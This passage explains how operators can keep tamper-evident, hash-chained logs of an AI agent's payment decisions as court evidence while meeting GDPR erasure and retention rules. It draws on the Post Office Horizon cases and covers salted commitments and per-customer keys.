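In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the branch's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. In many of the cases, there was no sign that prosecutors had obtained the detailed transaction data that might have revealed a fault. An Act of Parliament in May 2024 quashed most of the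 remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

A hash chain with outside checkpoints might have exposed remote changes to Horizon's old entries, but it would not have exposed shortfalls that were already false when the program first recorded them. Defendants needed access to the error reports and an independent record of the cash and transactions. A customer disputing an agent's payments would need similar evidence.

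From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The call did not itself change the law, so anyone preparing a criminal case would need to check whether legislation has followed.

Civil courts in England rarely exclude a log as hearsay, because the Civil Evidence Act 1995 removed that ground. The Act lists factors that affect how much weight a court gives a hearsay statement, including whether it was made at the time of the event and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent. A signature added when an entry is first written helps show when it was made, and a copy held by another company helps address concerns about motive.

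### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A full record of an agent's work can contain customers' names, account numbers and private messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary for that purpose. The AI Act's six-month retention minimum doesn't override these principles or justify logging every field. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI amendment passed, so the existing rules still apply.

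Different records therefore need different retention periods. Decision records are small and contain most of what an investigator needs to determine whether a payment was permitted. Transcripts contain far more personal data, most of which never matters. A shop might keep decision records for six years, the usual time limit for a contract claim in England, and transcripts for six months. Deleting the transcripts would destroy the best evidence of why an agent acted, so before the six months end, the shop should copy the transcript of any session that led to a complaint or an alert.

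The operator should also limit who can read the records. An engineer counting refusals by reason code doesn't need customers' names. The operator can keep names and account numbers in a separate store, give investigators access for a particular case, and log each time someone reads them.

#### Deleting a value without breaking the chain

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data. The organisation can refuse in some cases, such as when the law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. When no exception applies, the operator must be able to remove a customer's name from the log without breaking the hash chain.

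The solution has to be in place before the first entry. The software generates a long random salt for each sensitive value and computes

c = H(salt ‖ value)

The decision record contains only c, and the separate store holds the salt and the value. The chain and signatures cover the record, including c.

- To prove the value in court, the operator produces the salt and the value, and an expert recomputes c.
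- To delete the value, the operator erases the salt and the value, including any backups. The record hasn't changed, so the chain still verifies, and c is useless without the salt.

Each value needs its own salt. If one customer's five payments shared a salt, revealing it to prove one payment in court would let the other side test guesses about the other four.

Another method is to encrypt the value before logging it, using a separate key for each customer, and delete the key when the value is due for erasure. Deleting the key also makes copies held by auditors unreadable. This works only if the operator destroys every copy of the key, and only for as long as the encryption remains secure.

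Erasing a name may not make the rest of the entry anonymous. An order number, an amount and an exact time could still identify the customer to anyone with the payment processor's records. The operator may have to delete the whole entry, which is possible if the software hashes each record before adding it to the chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ H(record(i)))

If the chain is built from the hashes of records, the operator can delete a record and keep only its hash, and a verifier can still recompute the chain. Each record needs its own random salt, or someone who knows most of its fields could guess the others and check the guesses against the hash. This risk is also a reason to publish only hashes of whole batches on a blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

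Deleting all entries made before a certain date is simpler. If entries 1 to 1,000 have expired, the operator keeps h(1,000) and starts verifying at entry 1,001. An outside checkpoint taken at entry 1,000 shows that the operator didn't invent that starting value.

Before deleting log entries, the deletion program should check whether they are under a legal hold. Each deletion should create a new log entry that gives the range of entries deleted, the rule that required the deletion, the time, and the person or program responsible. Without this record, an investigator can't distinguish routine expiry from an attempt to hide something.

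If the operator has erased the recipient of a payment from its records, an auditor can check whether the manager approved that recipient only if another company still has a record of who was paid. Otherwise, the verdict on that payment is "undecidable".
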